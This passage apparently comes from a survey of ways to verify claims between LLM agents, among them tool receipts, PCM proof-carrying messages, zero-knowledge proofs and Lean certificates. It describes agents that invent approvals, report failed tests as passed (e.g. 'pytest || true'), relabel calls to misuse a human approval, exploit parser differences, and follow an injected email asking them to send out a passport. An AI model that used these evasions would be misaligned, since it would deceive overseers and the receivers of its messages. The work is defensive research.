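They also collected 25 real cases from two industrial companies and dropped four on which the technicians couldn't agree. G2CP found the right diagnosis in 18 of the remaining 21 cases, and free-text agents did in 11. G2CP fully resolved 15 and the free-text agents 7. They don't report results for the JSON or single-agent systems on these cases.

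Ben Khaled and Monticolo published a three-page version at the AAMAS conference in 2026, and some of its figures conflict with those in the full paper. The short version describes a graph of 367 nodes and 538 edges, while the full paper describes one of 1,247 nodes and 3,892 edges, yet the main results are identical. The short version also reports that G2CP diagnosed 19 of the 21 real cases correctly, while the full paper reports 18. The experiment's exact numbers deserve little weight until someone reproduces it.

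### Offers with a known optimum

In a negotiation, a program can recompute whether an offer follows the rules, but judging whether the offer is good requires information that the agents normally keep private. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tests agents in a setting where the researchers have that information. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods X and Y. The first agent values a unit of X at 2 points and a unit of Y at 1, while the second values X at 1 and Y at 2. Each agent knows only its own values.

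```
First agent takes all X, second takes all Y:  100×2 + 100×2 = 400
Each agent takes half of both goods:          (50×2 + 50×1) × 2 = 300
```

The even split reaches only 75% of the best possible total, although it looks fair. Albayaydh and Zhao specified offers and acceptances as structured messages for A2A, which each agent sends through an MCP tool. A proxy between the agents checks each message against a list of rules, for example that turn numbers increase by one and that nobody moves the deadline. It returns invalid messages to their senders.

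They ran 30 negotiations for each combination of model and method. The table gives the average share of the best total among completed deals, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Model | Free conversation | Structured messages | Structured and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

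Checking made the smaller model's results more consistent but barely changed the averages. For Llama 4 Scout, the reduction in spread is small enough to be due to chance. One would expect this from a check without access to the agents' values. The proxy can confirm that an offer of half of each good is valid, but it can't show either agent that a better deal exists.

Structured messages also made agreement easier for the software to recognize. Every structured negotiation ended in a deal, compared with 90% of Llama 3.1's free conversations. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three failed conversations and found that in two of them the agents had agreed in words the software didn't recognize.

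A badly written rule can make a precise check harmful. One published rule limits the two agents' latest claims on each good to a combined 100%. If one agent claims 80% of good X and the other replies by claiming 50%, the rule as written forbids the reply, although such counteroffers are ordinary bargaining.

The second test was an auction with three bidders, who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain by misstating its value. In Albayaydh and Zhao's message format, each bidder first sends a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its bid and a random number. After bidding closes, each bidder reveals its bid and random number, and the auctioneer recomputes the hash to confirm that the bid hasn't changed. Anyone who has the revealed bids can then recompute the winner and the price.

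A receiver cannot tell from these calculations whether a bid was honest. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids from 75 to 100. Only the researchers could tell which bids were honest, because they had set the values. The variation in bids made little difference here, since any bid in that range wins at a price of 65 if the others bid truthfully. A third task, in which three agents divided up five jobs, produced one agreement in 24 attempts and no usable comparison.

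### Replaying a log instead of a calculation

Language models often give different answers to the same input, so a receiver usually can't check a model's text by generating it again. *VST* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) divides the work in a financial research system into parts that software can recompute and parts it can only look up. One agent proposes *factors*, formulas meant to predict stock returns, and a second proposes ways to measure them and combine them into portfolios. Six evaluators review the results, and a report agent advises the two proposers.

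Every message is a record with three layers. The envelope identifies the sender, the receiver, who may read the message and the earlier state it builds on. The body holds the content, which may be plain text. The last layer names the log the message came from and records whether the system has accepted the message. In this system, "replay" means rebuilding an exchange from these records, not running the models again. Replay shows what the system recorded but wouldn't expose an entry that was false from the start. Li and colleagues keep the log append-only and don't claim that it would reveal tampering.

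The system recomputes results when it tries to skip ahead. A further model predicts the advice that the proposers would receive over the next few rounds. The proposers act on this prediction in a separate workspace, and the system keeps the outcome only if it passes four checks:

1. The predicted advice has the right form and goes only to the two proposers.
2. The new factors can run, and the portfolio and measures refer only to factors and data that exist.
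3. The evaluators, who never see the prediction, report no serious risk.
4. The factors and portfolios reach set quality thresholds when software recalculates their performance on historical data.

Ordinary software can repeat the first, second and fourth checks exactly. In the third, it can repeat the scoring of the evaluators' reports but not the judgments in them. In the main run, the system accepted 1,308 outcomes and rejected 33, 27 at the fourth check and 6 at the third, so every rejected outcome was well formed and consistent. The fourth check shows that a factor performed well on past data, but the factor can still fail on new data. The median of all 852 accepted portfolios lost money in the final test period.

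Li and colleagues also gave the predicting model the same information as free text. The outcomes passed the checks 97.5% of the time with either format. On data that neither version had used, the 100 factors that had looked best during development had a median Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.86 in the free-text version and 0.27 in the structured version. Each version ran only once, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that structured records improved the research. G2CP's accuracy gain doesn't contradict this, because G2CP changed what the agents retrieved as well as how they wrote it down.

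Most of the checks also worked with free text, because they test the resulting factors and portfolios. The structured version added one check, that predictions never reach an evaluator. This check requires only the address to be structured, so the message itself could be plain text.

### What the agents must share

B can recompute A's result only if both agents use the same data, the same names for things and the same rules for running a query. G2CP meets these conditions by having all agents share one graph. The graph's builders decide in advance which names refer to the same thing, so every message about order 81 uses the same node. Ben Khaled and Monticolo estimate that building a graph for a new field takes 200 to 500 hours.

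Access rules can also prevent a receiver from checking a message. In G2CP, each agent may follow only certain types of edge, and it asks another agent for help because that agent's role covers the edges it needs. The agent that asks may therefore lack permission to check the answer by rerunning the operation. An auditor with full access could check it later, but a refund based on the answer would already have been paid.

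The graph doesn't contain every fact. Two of G2CP's three wrong diagnoses in the real cases involved a custom-built part missing from the graph and a kind of failure that nobody had recorded. When a traversal returns nothing, the receiver can't tell whether the fact is false or just missing. If the employee approved the refund by phone and nobody entered it, B finds no approval and refuses a valid refund. B could also pay the customer twice, because it would find no reversal if the bank reversed the charge yesterday and the graph doesn't include bank data. The shop can treat an empty result as a "no" only for facts that its systems always record.

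Two agents can also hold different versions of the graph. G2CP agents keep local copies of the parts they use most, and a G2CP message has no field for the version the sender queried. Suppose A finds an approval at 10:00, the employee withdraws it at 10:05, and B reruns the query at 10:10. B gets a different result and can't tell whether A made a false report or the graph changed.

The shop could solve this by numbering the versions, keeping the old ones, and including the version number in each message. B would then run A's query on the version A used, to check whether A reported the result correctly, and on the current version, to check whether the approval still stands. This works within one shop, but a bank is unlikely to give B a copy of its records. B therefore can't rerun a query about the reversed charge and needs a record from the bank that it can check in some other way.

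## Can a receiver check what the sender says it did?

A bank that won't open its records to B can still send B a signed statement. If the bank signs "we have not reversed the charge on order 81", B can use the bank's public key to confirm that the statement came from the bank and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't show that the statement is true, so B has to trust the bank for that.

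B has less reason to trust A. If A's model reports an approval that never happened, A's software will sign the report with a valid key, and the signature will pass every check. An encrypted connection or a signed agent card doesn't help, since these also establish only who A is. B needs evidence from a party that observed the event and that A doesn't control.

### Receipts that the model cannot write

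Within a single agent, the software around the model can be that party. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system in which the model only requests tool calls and the surrounding software runs them. For each call, the software writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as names and prices. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model cannot access. If the model later reports five emails from a customer, a program can look up the receipt and find that the tool returned three. If the model reports a search that never took place, the program will find no receipt for it.

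Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 synthetic responses, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. NabaOS reportedly caught 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and took about 12 milliseconds per response. The 91% figure is doubtful, because the six kinds of error were equally common and their detection rates average only 87%. Those rates ranged from 94% for invented tool calls to 78% for invented sources.

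B couldn't safely use such receipts from A. NabaOS uses the same secret key to sign and check a receipt, so B would need the key held by the software around A, and anyone with that key can forge receipts.

### A log that the agent cannot change

*PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages; Ghosh, 2026) presents a protocol that solves this problem with public keys. The "proof" is signed evidence, not a formal derivation.

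Under PCM, A's tool calls go first to an *attesting signer*, a service that A can't control because it runs under another user account or on another machine. The signer holds all the keys. It allows a call, denies it or asks a person, and it records the decision. A separate program, the *executor*, runs the calls that matter and reports their results directly to the signer. A can run other calls itself and report the results, but the signer marks these as self-reported. The signer bases this mark on who delivered the report, so A can't avoid it by writing "run by the executor" in its own report.

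The signer keeps its records in an append-only *Merkle log*, a list that can only grow and that a single hash summarizes. With four records, r0 to r3, and a hash function H, the calculation looks like this:

```
h0 = H(r0)    h1 = H(r1)    h2 = H(r2)    h3 = H(r3)
h01 = H(h0, h1)             h23 = H(h2, h3)
root = H(h01, h23)
```

The signer produces a *checkpoint* by signing the root together with the number of records. To show that r2 is in the log, A sends B the record and an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes h3 and h01. B computes h2 from the record, then h23, then the root, and compares the result with the signed root. If A has changed a single character of r2, the roots differ. Each additional hash doubles the number of records a proof can cover, so a proof for a log of a million records needs 20 hashes.

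To send a message, A writes the request and its claims, attaches the records that support each claim, and asks the signer to sign everything. The signer refuses if A has put another agent's name in the sender field. It also adds the time and a number that it uses only once. B, not the signer, checks the claims. B has installed the signer's public key in advance, so it can check the message without contacting anyone.

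PCM has four types of claim, and B's verifier gives each claim one of three results:

| Claim | Proven by | Unproven, for example, if | Failed, for example, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test command passed | The executor's record that exactly this command succeeded | Only A reported the result | The executor recorded a failure |
| A named person approved a call | Linked records of the call, the question and the person's answer | A attached no records | Another agent gave the approval |
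| A reached a server | A network monitor's record of a connection, or the executor's record of a successful web request | The records show only an attempt to connect | The records concern another server |
| A wrote a file | The executor's record of a write with this path and content | The recorded path is relative and may lead to another file | The content has a different hash |

The verifier rejects the whole message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but at least one is unproven, the verdict is "accept-unproven", and B should treat the unproven claims as backed only by A's word. B can also require proof of certain claims and reject any message without it.

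### The refund, claim by claim

Ghosh uses the same example of a $120 refund on order 81. The amount in the message is 12000 because PCM's money fields use a currency's smallest unit, so A and B can't confuse dollars with cents.

A claims that the tests passed and names the command, `pytest tests/test_refund.py`. B's verifier looks for a call with exactly this command and for the executor's record that it succeeded. The log stores each call's arguments only as a hash, computed with a random value that the signer gives to A. A reveals the arguments and the random value for this one call, B recomputes the hash, and the arguments of A's other calls stay hidden. If A ran the tests itself instead of through the executor, the claim is unproven even if they passed.

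A dishonest agent could ask the executor to run `pytest || true`, which reports success whether or not the tests pass. PCM rejects this claim, even though the record behind it is genuine, because the command must begin with one of 42 known test programs and contain no characters with a special meaning in a command line. An allowed command can still succeed without running any tests, as `go test -run NONE` does. B should therefore keep its own list of commands it accepts as tests of the billing code.

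A also claims that it fetched the order from a named server. A network monitor's record of at least one completed connection proves that A reached the server, but it doesn't show what the server replied, so A could still misreport the order. The executor's records, by contrast, count a "page not found" reply as a failed request, so A's claim fails even though A reached the server.

### What did the employee approve?

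The third claim is that Alice, the employee who handles approvals, approved the refund. An early draft of PCM had a serious error here because an agent chooses the labels of its own calls. A could ask to read a harmless file and label the call "refund-81-approved". Alice would see a request to read a file and say yes. A would then claim that Alice had approved "refund-81-approved", and the verifier would find her genuine answer in the log and accept the claim.

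PCM now requires three linked records: the signer's decision about the call, the question it asked Alice, and her answer. The signer assigns the identifiers that link them, and the decision record contains the name of the tool. With all three, the verifier can see that Alice approved a call to `read_file`. The verifier accepts answers only from approvers registered with the shop, and never from A's own operator.

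The linked records can still be about a different refund. In the first round of tests, a receiver that relied on the verdict alone accepted six messages in which the approval was for a smaller refund or another call, such as a $5 approval used to support a $50 request. PCM had left the receiver to compare the approval with the request. A can now add a flag, `covers`, which makes the verifier compare the approved tool and arguments with the request. If the shop requires an approval for refunds, only a claim with this flag meets the requirement.

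### Permission that can only narrow

Alice doesn't have to approve every refund separately. She can approve a *grant*, which permits an agent to send one kind of request within stated limits until a stated time. If the grant allows delegation, its holder can ask the signer to issue a narrower grant to another agent. Suppose Alice gives a planning agent permission to refund order 81, and the planning agent passes part of it to A:

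| Step | Amount | Order | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's grant to the planning agent | Up to $200 | 81 | Until 18:00 |
| The planning agent's grant to A | Up to $150 | 81 | Until 17:30 |
| A's request to B | $120 | 81 | Sent at 17:10 |

The signer issues the second grant only if each condition of the first follows from a condition of the second. A limit of $150 implies a limit of $200, but a limit of $300 doesn't, and neither does a grant that leaves the amount out. B's verifier repeats the comparison for the whole chain and also checks the request against every grant in it. If Sat(C) is the set of requests that satisfy the conditions C, the chain guarantees:

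```
request ∈ Sat(C_last) ⊆ … ⊆ Sat(C_first)
```

Ghosh uses a fixed table to decide whether one condition implies another. This method is sound but incomplete. For example, the table can't be used to show that "at least 81 and at most 81" implies "equal to 81". But every verifier can apply the table in the same way, without a general reasoning program.

The limits apply to each request separately. A could send B two requests for $120 within the hour, and both would pass, although together they exceed $200. PCM catches an exact copy of a message, but the second request would be a new message with a new number. To prevent a double refund, the shop can include a request identifier in the grant's conditions and have B pay only once per identifier. Alice also can't withdraw a grant, but it expires within 24 hours of her approval.

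### One address, two readings

A verifier may read a record differently from the software that carried out the action. For example, some programs treat a number with a leading zero as base 8, so they read the web address `http://0127.0.0.1/` as 87.0.0.1. macOS's address lookup ignores the zero, so the connection goes to 127.0.0.1, the computer itself. An early version of PCM used the base-8 reading, so A could contact its own machine and produce a proof that it had reached the server at 87.0.0.1.

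Two verifiers can also give different results for the same message. The number `1e400` is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. One verifier's software read it as infinity and the other's reported an error, so their results differed on five test messages. An attacker who knows about such a difference can send its message to whichever agent runs the more lenient verifier.

PCM therefore accepts a server address only in a form that all the programs named in its specification read the same way. It treats a claim with an address in any other form as unproven, and the verifier sends back instructions for rewriting it. The specification comes with 187 test messages and their expected results, so developers can check that a new verifier gives the same results as the existing ones. This strictness also affects honest senders. Of 35 true messages with unusual spellings, PCM accepted 5, marked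 12 as accept-unproven and rejected 18, including some that gave the amount as 12000.0.

### The benchmark of 712 lies

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from runs in which a real signer recorded real test suites, file writes and web requests to a local server. Of these, 712 were false. They fell into 16 classes, including invented events, failed tests reported as passed, records borrowed from another session, repeated messages and widened grants. The labels came from what happened in the run, not from a verifier.

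PCM rejected 626 of the false messages, marked 76 as accept-unproven and accepted 10, all of which relied on outdated evidence. In five of the ten, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the test suite had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that it had since overwritten. Of 83 honest messages, PCM accepted 69 and marked 12 as accept-unproven because they lacked the `covers` flag. It rejected the other two because the server had replied "page not found".

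Ghosh also modelled what a receiver could check under six existing protocols:

| Protocol | What the receiver can check | False messages accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing relevant to the claims | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | Who published the agent's description | 712 |
| uAgents | Who signed the message, and for whom | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with a replay check | Who signed the web request, and whether it is a repeat | 682 |
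| SCITT | Whether a record is in a trusted log | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Whether a person authorized a purchase | 509 |
| AP2 | Whether a person authorized a purchase | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | All of the above for these three | 365 |
| PCM | Whether independent records support the claim | 10 |

The comparison with SCITT shows most clearly what PCM adds. SCITT catches forged records, but it has no rule about which record supports which claim, so a sender can attach a genuine record of a failed test to the claim that the test passed. The two payment protocols caught most of the lies about permission. They accepted all 450 lies about tests, servers and files, which they were never meant to check, so much of the gap in the table reflects a difference in purpose. AP2's figure is also uncertain, because its model rejected 63 false approvals only because the test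 messages lacked data it required. Without those rejections, it would have accepted 567 lies in total.

These results need independent confirmation. Ghosh designed the protocol and wrote the benchmark. Ghosh also modelled the rivals after seeing the PCM results, working from their specifications without running their software. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then corrected the faults behind 13 of them, added 47 messages to test the corrections, and ran the benchmark again. The ten errors come from this second run, which tested PCM largely on the same lies Ghosh had used to improve it. Since Ghosh also chose the classes and their sizes, the 1.4% error rate does not estimate how often a real agent's lie would succeed. A stronger test would use new lies, written by people trying to defeat the published version.

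Ghosh set four targets before the first run and reports that PCM missed two of them in the final run. It accepted ten lies, when the target was none, and proved 76 of 78 honest claims, short of the 99% target. PCM met the other two targets. All 72 claims backed only by an agent's own report came out unproven, and the two verifiers agreed on all 926 messages.

The checks require little computing time or data. A message with one claim has a median size of 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, depending on the type of claim, which is roughly 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without evidence. A message with three claims is 11.7 kilobytes. The median checking time was 0.8 milliseconds with one verifier and 1.2 milliseconds with the other. The sender may also have to wait about a second for a checkpoint that includes its latest records.

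### What the guarantees depend on

Ghosh proves five properties of the protocol. Each holds only under certain assumptions, in addition to the security of the signatures and hashes:

| What B can rely on | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The signer signed exactly this message for A | The signer signs only for the agent that asks |
| The attached records are in the log and come from A's session | The signer records events honestly |
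| A's own reports alone never prove a claim | The signer, the executor and the network monitor report honestly |
| The request stays within what a registered person approved | The signer issues a first grant only after such an approval |
| B accepts each message at most once, even after a restart | The clocks roughly agree, and all copies of B share one list of past messages |

A's model isn't in the right-hand column, so these properties hold even if an attacker's text fully controls the model. The trusted base does include the signer, though. In the current version, a single key signs messages, grants and checkpoints, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. The thief could forge Alice's approval, the log entry that records it and a grant with no time limit, and B would accept them.

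Outside witnesses can reduce part of this risk. A witness adds its own signature to a checkpoint only if the new log extends the one it saw before, so a thief can't replace the log's history unnoticed. But witnesses don't sign messages or grants. If B learns of a theft, it has to stop accepting the key and treat everything it accepted since the theft as unverified. Ghosh defers a separate key for messages and grants to a later version.

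Whoever runs the signer has the same power as a thief. If the shop runs it, PCM protects B from a lying agent inside the shop. If a supplier runs it for its own agents, B has to trust the supplier. Likewise, B has to trust the bank if the bank runs its own signer. PCM has no claim type for a reversed charge, so an ordinary signed statement from the bank remains better evidence of one.

### Stale evidence and missing records

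A PCM claim states that an event happened, but a later event can reverse its effect. If Alice withdraws her approval, her first answer stays in the log and A can still prove that she gave it. B can refuse old evidence, for example by requiring that even the oldest attached record is less than a minute old, but Alice could still have withdrawn her approval within that minute. The problem is completely solvable for files, because a receiver that has the file can compute its hash and compare it with the claim.

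The sender also chooses which records to attach. If A ran an unreliable test suite ten times and it passed once, A can attach only the record of the pass. Ghosh has designed an extension in which the signer adds the position of A's latest record to each message, and A must attach every record from the cited event up to that position. The receiver would then see any later failures, and each extra record would add about one kilobyte. The receiver would still not see A's other sessions or changes made by other programs.

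A refund can be a mistake even when the records are complete and recent. If the bank has already reversed the charge, A's message can pass every check and the customer still gets the money twice. The grant limits the loss to $200 per request, but only checking the bank's data could prevent it.

### Proofs that hide the message

PCM requires A to show B the relevant records. Sometimes the checker shouldn't see them, as when an outside auditor examines agents that handle customers' private data. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

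Jing and Qi (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents*, apply such proofs to MCP. After two agents exchange messages as usual, one of them gives an auditor a hash of each message, a count for each of eight message types, and a proof. The proof shows that the agent knows messages with these hashes, that each has the expected format, and that the counts are right. The messages are hidden from the auditor but not from either agent.

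B would want to know far more than this about a refund. The proof covers messages of at most 64 bytes, and A's refund record is about three times as long. The proof also doesn't show that the messages were sent. The agent computes the hashes itself, and in the published protocol the auditor never compares them with the other agent's, so an agent could invent a conversation and prove correct counts for it. Jing and Qi also describe proofs of how much text a model processed and of whether its output is authentic, but they give a construction only for counting messages.

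The privacy is also weaker than the paper claims. Its hash includes no random value, so an attacker who picks two messages can hash both and see which hash fits the proof. This contradicts the paper's theorem that such an attacker can't tell which message a proof is about. An auditor could also identify a short, predictable message by hashing guesses. PCM avoids this by including a random value in each hash of a call's arguments.

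Jing and Qi put the overhead below 4.14% of the total communication cost, though they give this figure for making the proofs in some passages and for checking them in another. The agents make the proofs after the conversation, so the proofs don't delay their messages. All parties must also trust the authority that generates the system's public parameters, because a dishonest one could keep the means to forge proofs.

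A proof about a single number is more useful for a refund. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026), one agent proves to another that a private amount is within a limit. Suppose the shop's compliance agent has to confirm that a refund is at most $200 but has no need to know the amount. A first sends a *commitment*, a value that hides the amount *v* but fixes it, so that A can't change it later:

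```
Commitment:             C = v·G + r·H
Distance to the limit:  D = limit·G − C = (limit − v)·G − r·H
A proves:               0 ≤ v < 2^32   and   0 ≤ limit − v < 2^32
```

G and H are public elements of a mathematical group in which multiplying is easy and reversing the multiplication is infeasible. The random number *r* hides *v*. The compliance agent can compute D from C and the public limit without learning *v*. If *v* exceeded the limit, the difference would be negative and would wrap around to a very large positive number in this group, so A couldn't prove that it is below 2^32.

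One 32-bit range proof was 608 bytes long and took 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check. The comparison needs two such proofs or one that combines them. The proofs work only for precise conditions, such as a limit or membership in a list, so they could not show that a note to a customer is polite.

The proof covers only the number A committed to, which may differ from the number in the order system. A could commit to $120 while preparing a $900 refund, and the proof would still be valid. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. The preferred remedy is to run the proving program next to the database and have the database sign the commitment, so that A never handles the number. Another is to run the program in an enclave, a protected part of a processor that can certify which program it is running. Gopalakrishna built the second version but tested it only with a mock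 certifying authority whose key anyone can derive, so its security on real hardware is untested.

In principle, A could also prove in zero knowledge that a particular language model produced its message. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to make such a proof for one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. Basu objects that the proof would not show that the message is true, because a model can run exactly as designed and still report an approval that nobody gave.

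## Can a message carry a formal proof?

A signed approval shows B that an employee agreed to the refund, but B may also need evidence that the payment won't break any of the shop's rules. A can attach a formal proof of this to its request. B checks the proof before it pays, so it doesn't have to trust A or A's model.

The technique started with *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula described in 1997. The sender of a program includes a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi apply the same idea to agents in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which requires a proof for every tool call.

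### Why checking a proof is easier than finding one

A formal proof is a series of steps in a precise language. Each step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. A checker compares each step with the rules mechanically. Finding a proof requires choosing among an unlimited number of possible steps. In a language as expressive as that of Lean, the proof checker that Bollig and colleagues used, no algorithm can tell for every statement whether a proof exists.

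Many other problems are easier to check than to solve. Suppose a bank deposit should equal the total of some of 60 unpaid invoices. There are more than a quintillion combinations to try, but if A sends a list of the matching invoices, B only has to add them up.

This division of labor suits an unreliable language model. If the model writes nine wrong proofs and then a correct one, the checker rejects the nine and accepts the tenth. The mistakes waste time but don't lead to a wrong payment, provided that B asked for a proof of the right statement.

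### A certificate for the refund

A *certificate* is a formal object, sent with a message, that a small program can check to establish a stated property. Koomullil (2026) designed one for agents' actions in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*. It contains the action, its arguments, and the state of the system before and after. It also contains a *precondition*, which must hold before the action, a *postcondition*, which must hold afterwards, and a proof of each, which Lean checks.

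For the refund, the state could be the balance in cents of the account that B pays from:

```
Action:          refund
Arguments:       order = 81, amount = 12000
State before:    balance = 50000
State after:     balance = 38000

Precondition:    order = 81  and  0 < amount ≤ 20000
Proof:           81 = 81,  0 < 12000,  12000 ≤ 20000

Postcondition:   balance after = balance before − amount
Proof:           38000 = 50000 − 12000
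```

The certificate also needs a proof that the formal description of a refund leads from the first state to the second. Here is the same request next to one in which A's model has added a zero:

| Statement | Request for $120 | Request for $1,200 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is 81 | True | True | Proved |
| The amount is at most 20,000 cents | True | False, so B refuses | Proved if true |
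| The balance falls by exactly the amount | True | B never pays | Proved from the recorded balances |
| The recorded balances match the real account | Unknown | Unknown | Assumed |
| The payment service pays the customer of order 81 | Unknown | Unknown | Assumed |
| The shop charged this customer twice | Unknown | Unknown | Not in the certificate |

B can check the precondition before the payment but the postcondition only afterward. If the payment service deducts an unexpected one-dollar fee, the balance falls to 37,900 and the second proof fails. B learns that something went wrong only after the customer has the money.

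In Koomullil's outline, the two conditions are fields of the certificate, so B has to compare them with its own rules. Otherwise A could fill in a precondition that is always true, such as 1 = 1, and send a valid proof of it.

### When a proof does more than a direct check

B could easily compare 12,000 with 20,000 on its own, so a proof adds little here. The same is true of all Koomullil's action conditions, because they are decidable and a program can evaluate them directly. A proof is more useful when a rule has to hold for many possible outcomes.

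Ciliberto and colleagues built their system, PC2, for rules of this kind. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and get a visa. The contract sets three conditions:

```
total committed, including fees  ≤  €2,000
recipients of the passport  ⊆  {consulate}
recorded rating of every booked hotel  ≥  7
```

The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and controls the tools. For each call, the Airlock uses the contract, formal descriptions of the tools, and the information the agent can see to work out what the agent must prove. Informally, the agent must prove that if the contract holds before the call, it will still hold during and after the call, whatever the tool returns. The Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

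The contract doesn't need a separate limit for each payment. The agent can spend €900 on the first night and decide later how to divide the rest, as long as each proof covers the total. Someone writing ordinary permission rules would have to anticipate every situation in which a permitted action could cause harm. Under PC2, the agent has to do this only for the action it wants to take next.

In the paper's example session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the statement to be proved is false and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5. It requests one again, gets the same recorded 5, and books a hotel rated 8 instead. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address. The call to send it also fails, because the address isn't the consulate's. The Airlock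 can reject both calls without recognizing the commission as a conflict of interest or the email as an attack.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold throughout execution for any agent, including a malicious one. The theorem assumes that the Airlock works and that its descriptions of the tools are accurate. It covers one agent under one contract.

### Chains of certificates

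Koomullil combines action certificates into a *trajectory certificate*, a list in which each action starts in the state where the previous one ended:

```
state before action 2  =  state after action 1
state before action 3  =  state after action 2
```

After the $120 refund, the next certificate must start with a balance of 38,000 cents. But like the limits in a PCM grant, the precondition applies to each request separately, so a second $120 refund on order 81 would pass. To prevent this, the shop would have to track the total refunded on each order in the state and apply the limit to that total. The second refund would then bring the total to 24,000 cents, above the limit of 20,000, and B would refuse.

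Koomullil gives an invented example of an agent that deletes old draft notes. The software deletes a file only if it is more than 30 days old, belongs to the user and is in an allowed folder. A 52-day-old note meets these conditions, so the software deletes it. The agent then proposes to delete a design document that belongs to the whole team. The precondition is false, so the software leaves the file alone and reports the failed condition to the agent. No valid trajectory certificate can contain that step. The software continues with the steps that pass and carries out seven of nine deletions.

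Koomullil also ran a small test with real software. Koomullil first tried to trick GPT-5 into harmful file operations, but the model refused more than 95% of the time, so Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions directly into the agent's runs to test the check independently of the model's behavior. The certificates blocked 12 of them, while a list of forbidden text patterns blocked 5. The certificates allowed all six legitimate actions, such as deletions, but with so few cases the true rate of wrongly blocked actions could be as high as 46%.

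The test failed because the software blocked less than its target of 95% of the unsafe actions. None of the six that got through was due to an error in Lean. Five were deletions within a permitted total of five, and the software blocked the sixth deletion. Koomullil reasonably argues that these five broke no rule. In the other, more serious case, the agent moved a recently changed file, and the rule for moving files had no condition about age.

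### Proofs about a whole workflow

A certificate for one action can't show that the agent will have the information it needs three steps later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use Lean to check an agent's *workflow*, the written plan of steps it will follow, before the agent starts. The check has three layers:

| Layer | What it examines | Example in the refund |
|---|---|---|
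| Structure | Steps, connections and types of variables | The payment step reads an order number that no earlier step writes |
| Meaning | Whether earlier steps are supposed to establish what each step needs | The payment step needs an approval that no earlier step obtains |
| Completed run | Whether each step did what it was supposed to do | The approval step finished without an answer from the employee |

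The second layer assumes that whenever a step's precondition holds, the model can carry out the step and establish its postcondition. This assumption is called *LLMExec*. Lean proves that each step's precondition follows from what earlier steps are supposed to establish. This shows that the plan is consistent, but not that the model will follow it correctly. If the model invents an approval at the approval step, the plan still passes, and only the third layer might catch the error after the run.

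A language model writes the conditions from each step's instructions. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors. Correcting the errors didn't change which workflows passed. Lean or another ordinary program could test 1,302 of the conditions on a completed run, and the other 158 needed a language model's judgment.

To see whether the check predicts success, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows for each of two tasks. The coding task consisted of 50 difficult software bugs from SWE-Bench-Verified, and the reading task of 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench. For each task, they ran three workflows that had passed the second layer and three that had failed it, with five different models:

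| Task | Workflows that passed | Workflows that failed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 58.3% solved | 43.5% solved | 14.8 points (10.0 to 19.6) |
| Reading | 36.6% correct | 27.5% correct | 9.1 points (5.7 to 13.1) |

Each group has only three workflows, so other features of those workflows may explain some of the difference. A repair experiment gives more direct evidence. One failing coding workflow ran its steps without access to earlier conversation, so the step that tested a fix had no record of how the agent had made it. Wang and colleagues changed only the type of step, to give it that context, and the workflow passed the check. The share of problems solved rose from 52% to 62% with GPT-5.2 and from 48% to 60% with GLM-5.

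A language model was less useful for judging the coding workflows. GPT-5.5 gave the three failing workflows higher scores on average than the three passing ones. It may have missed problems that depend on which information reaches which step, since these are hard to see in a written plan.

Wang and colleagues also used the third layer to improve workflows after failed runs. In one run, the agent accepted a bug fix although some tests still failed. The third layer traced the problem to the step that verified the fix, a model rewrote that step's instructions, and the next run succeeded. This method, LeanEvolve, raised the share of coding problems solved from 56.9% to 64.4%, although some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. On reading questions that the agents had first answered wrongly, revisions guided by the formal check corrected 22%, compared with 15% for revisions by a model alone.

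### How often do models find the proofs?

Neither Koomullil's test nor the Lean4Agent experiments measured how often a language model writes a proof that the checker accepts, so the 12 blocked actions and the workflows that passed are not success rates for proof writing. Koomullil's conditions are simple enough for software to evaluate, and Lean4Agent generates its proofs about workflows automatically.

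For a refund certificate, finding the proof is hardly a problem, because Lean can settle arithmetic of this kind automatically. For harder statements, the best indication comes from work on algorithms. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to write algorithms and prove them correct under human supervision. They verified 37 algorithms, with more than 2,300 intermediate results. Four of them show how widely the effort varied:

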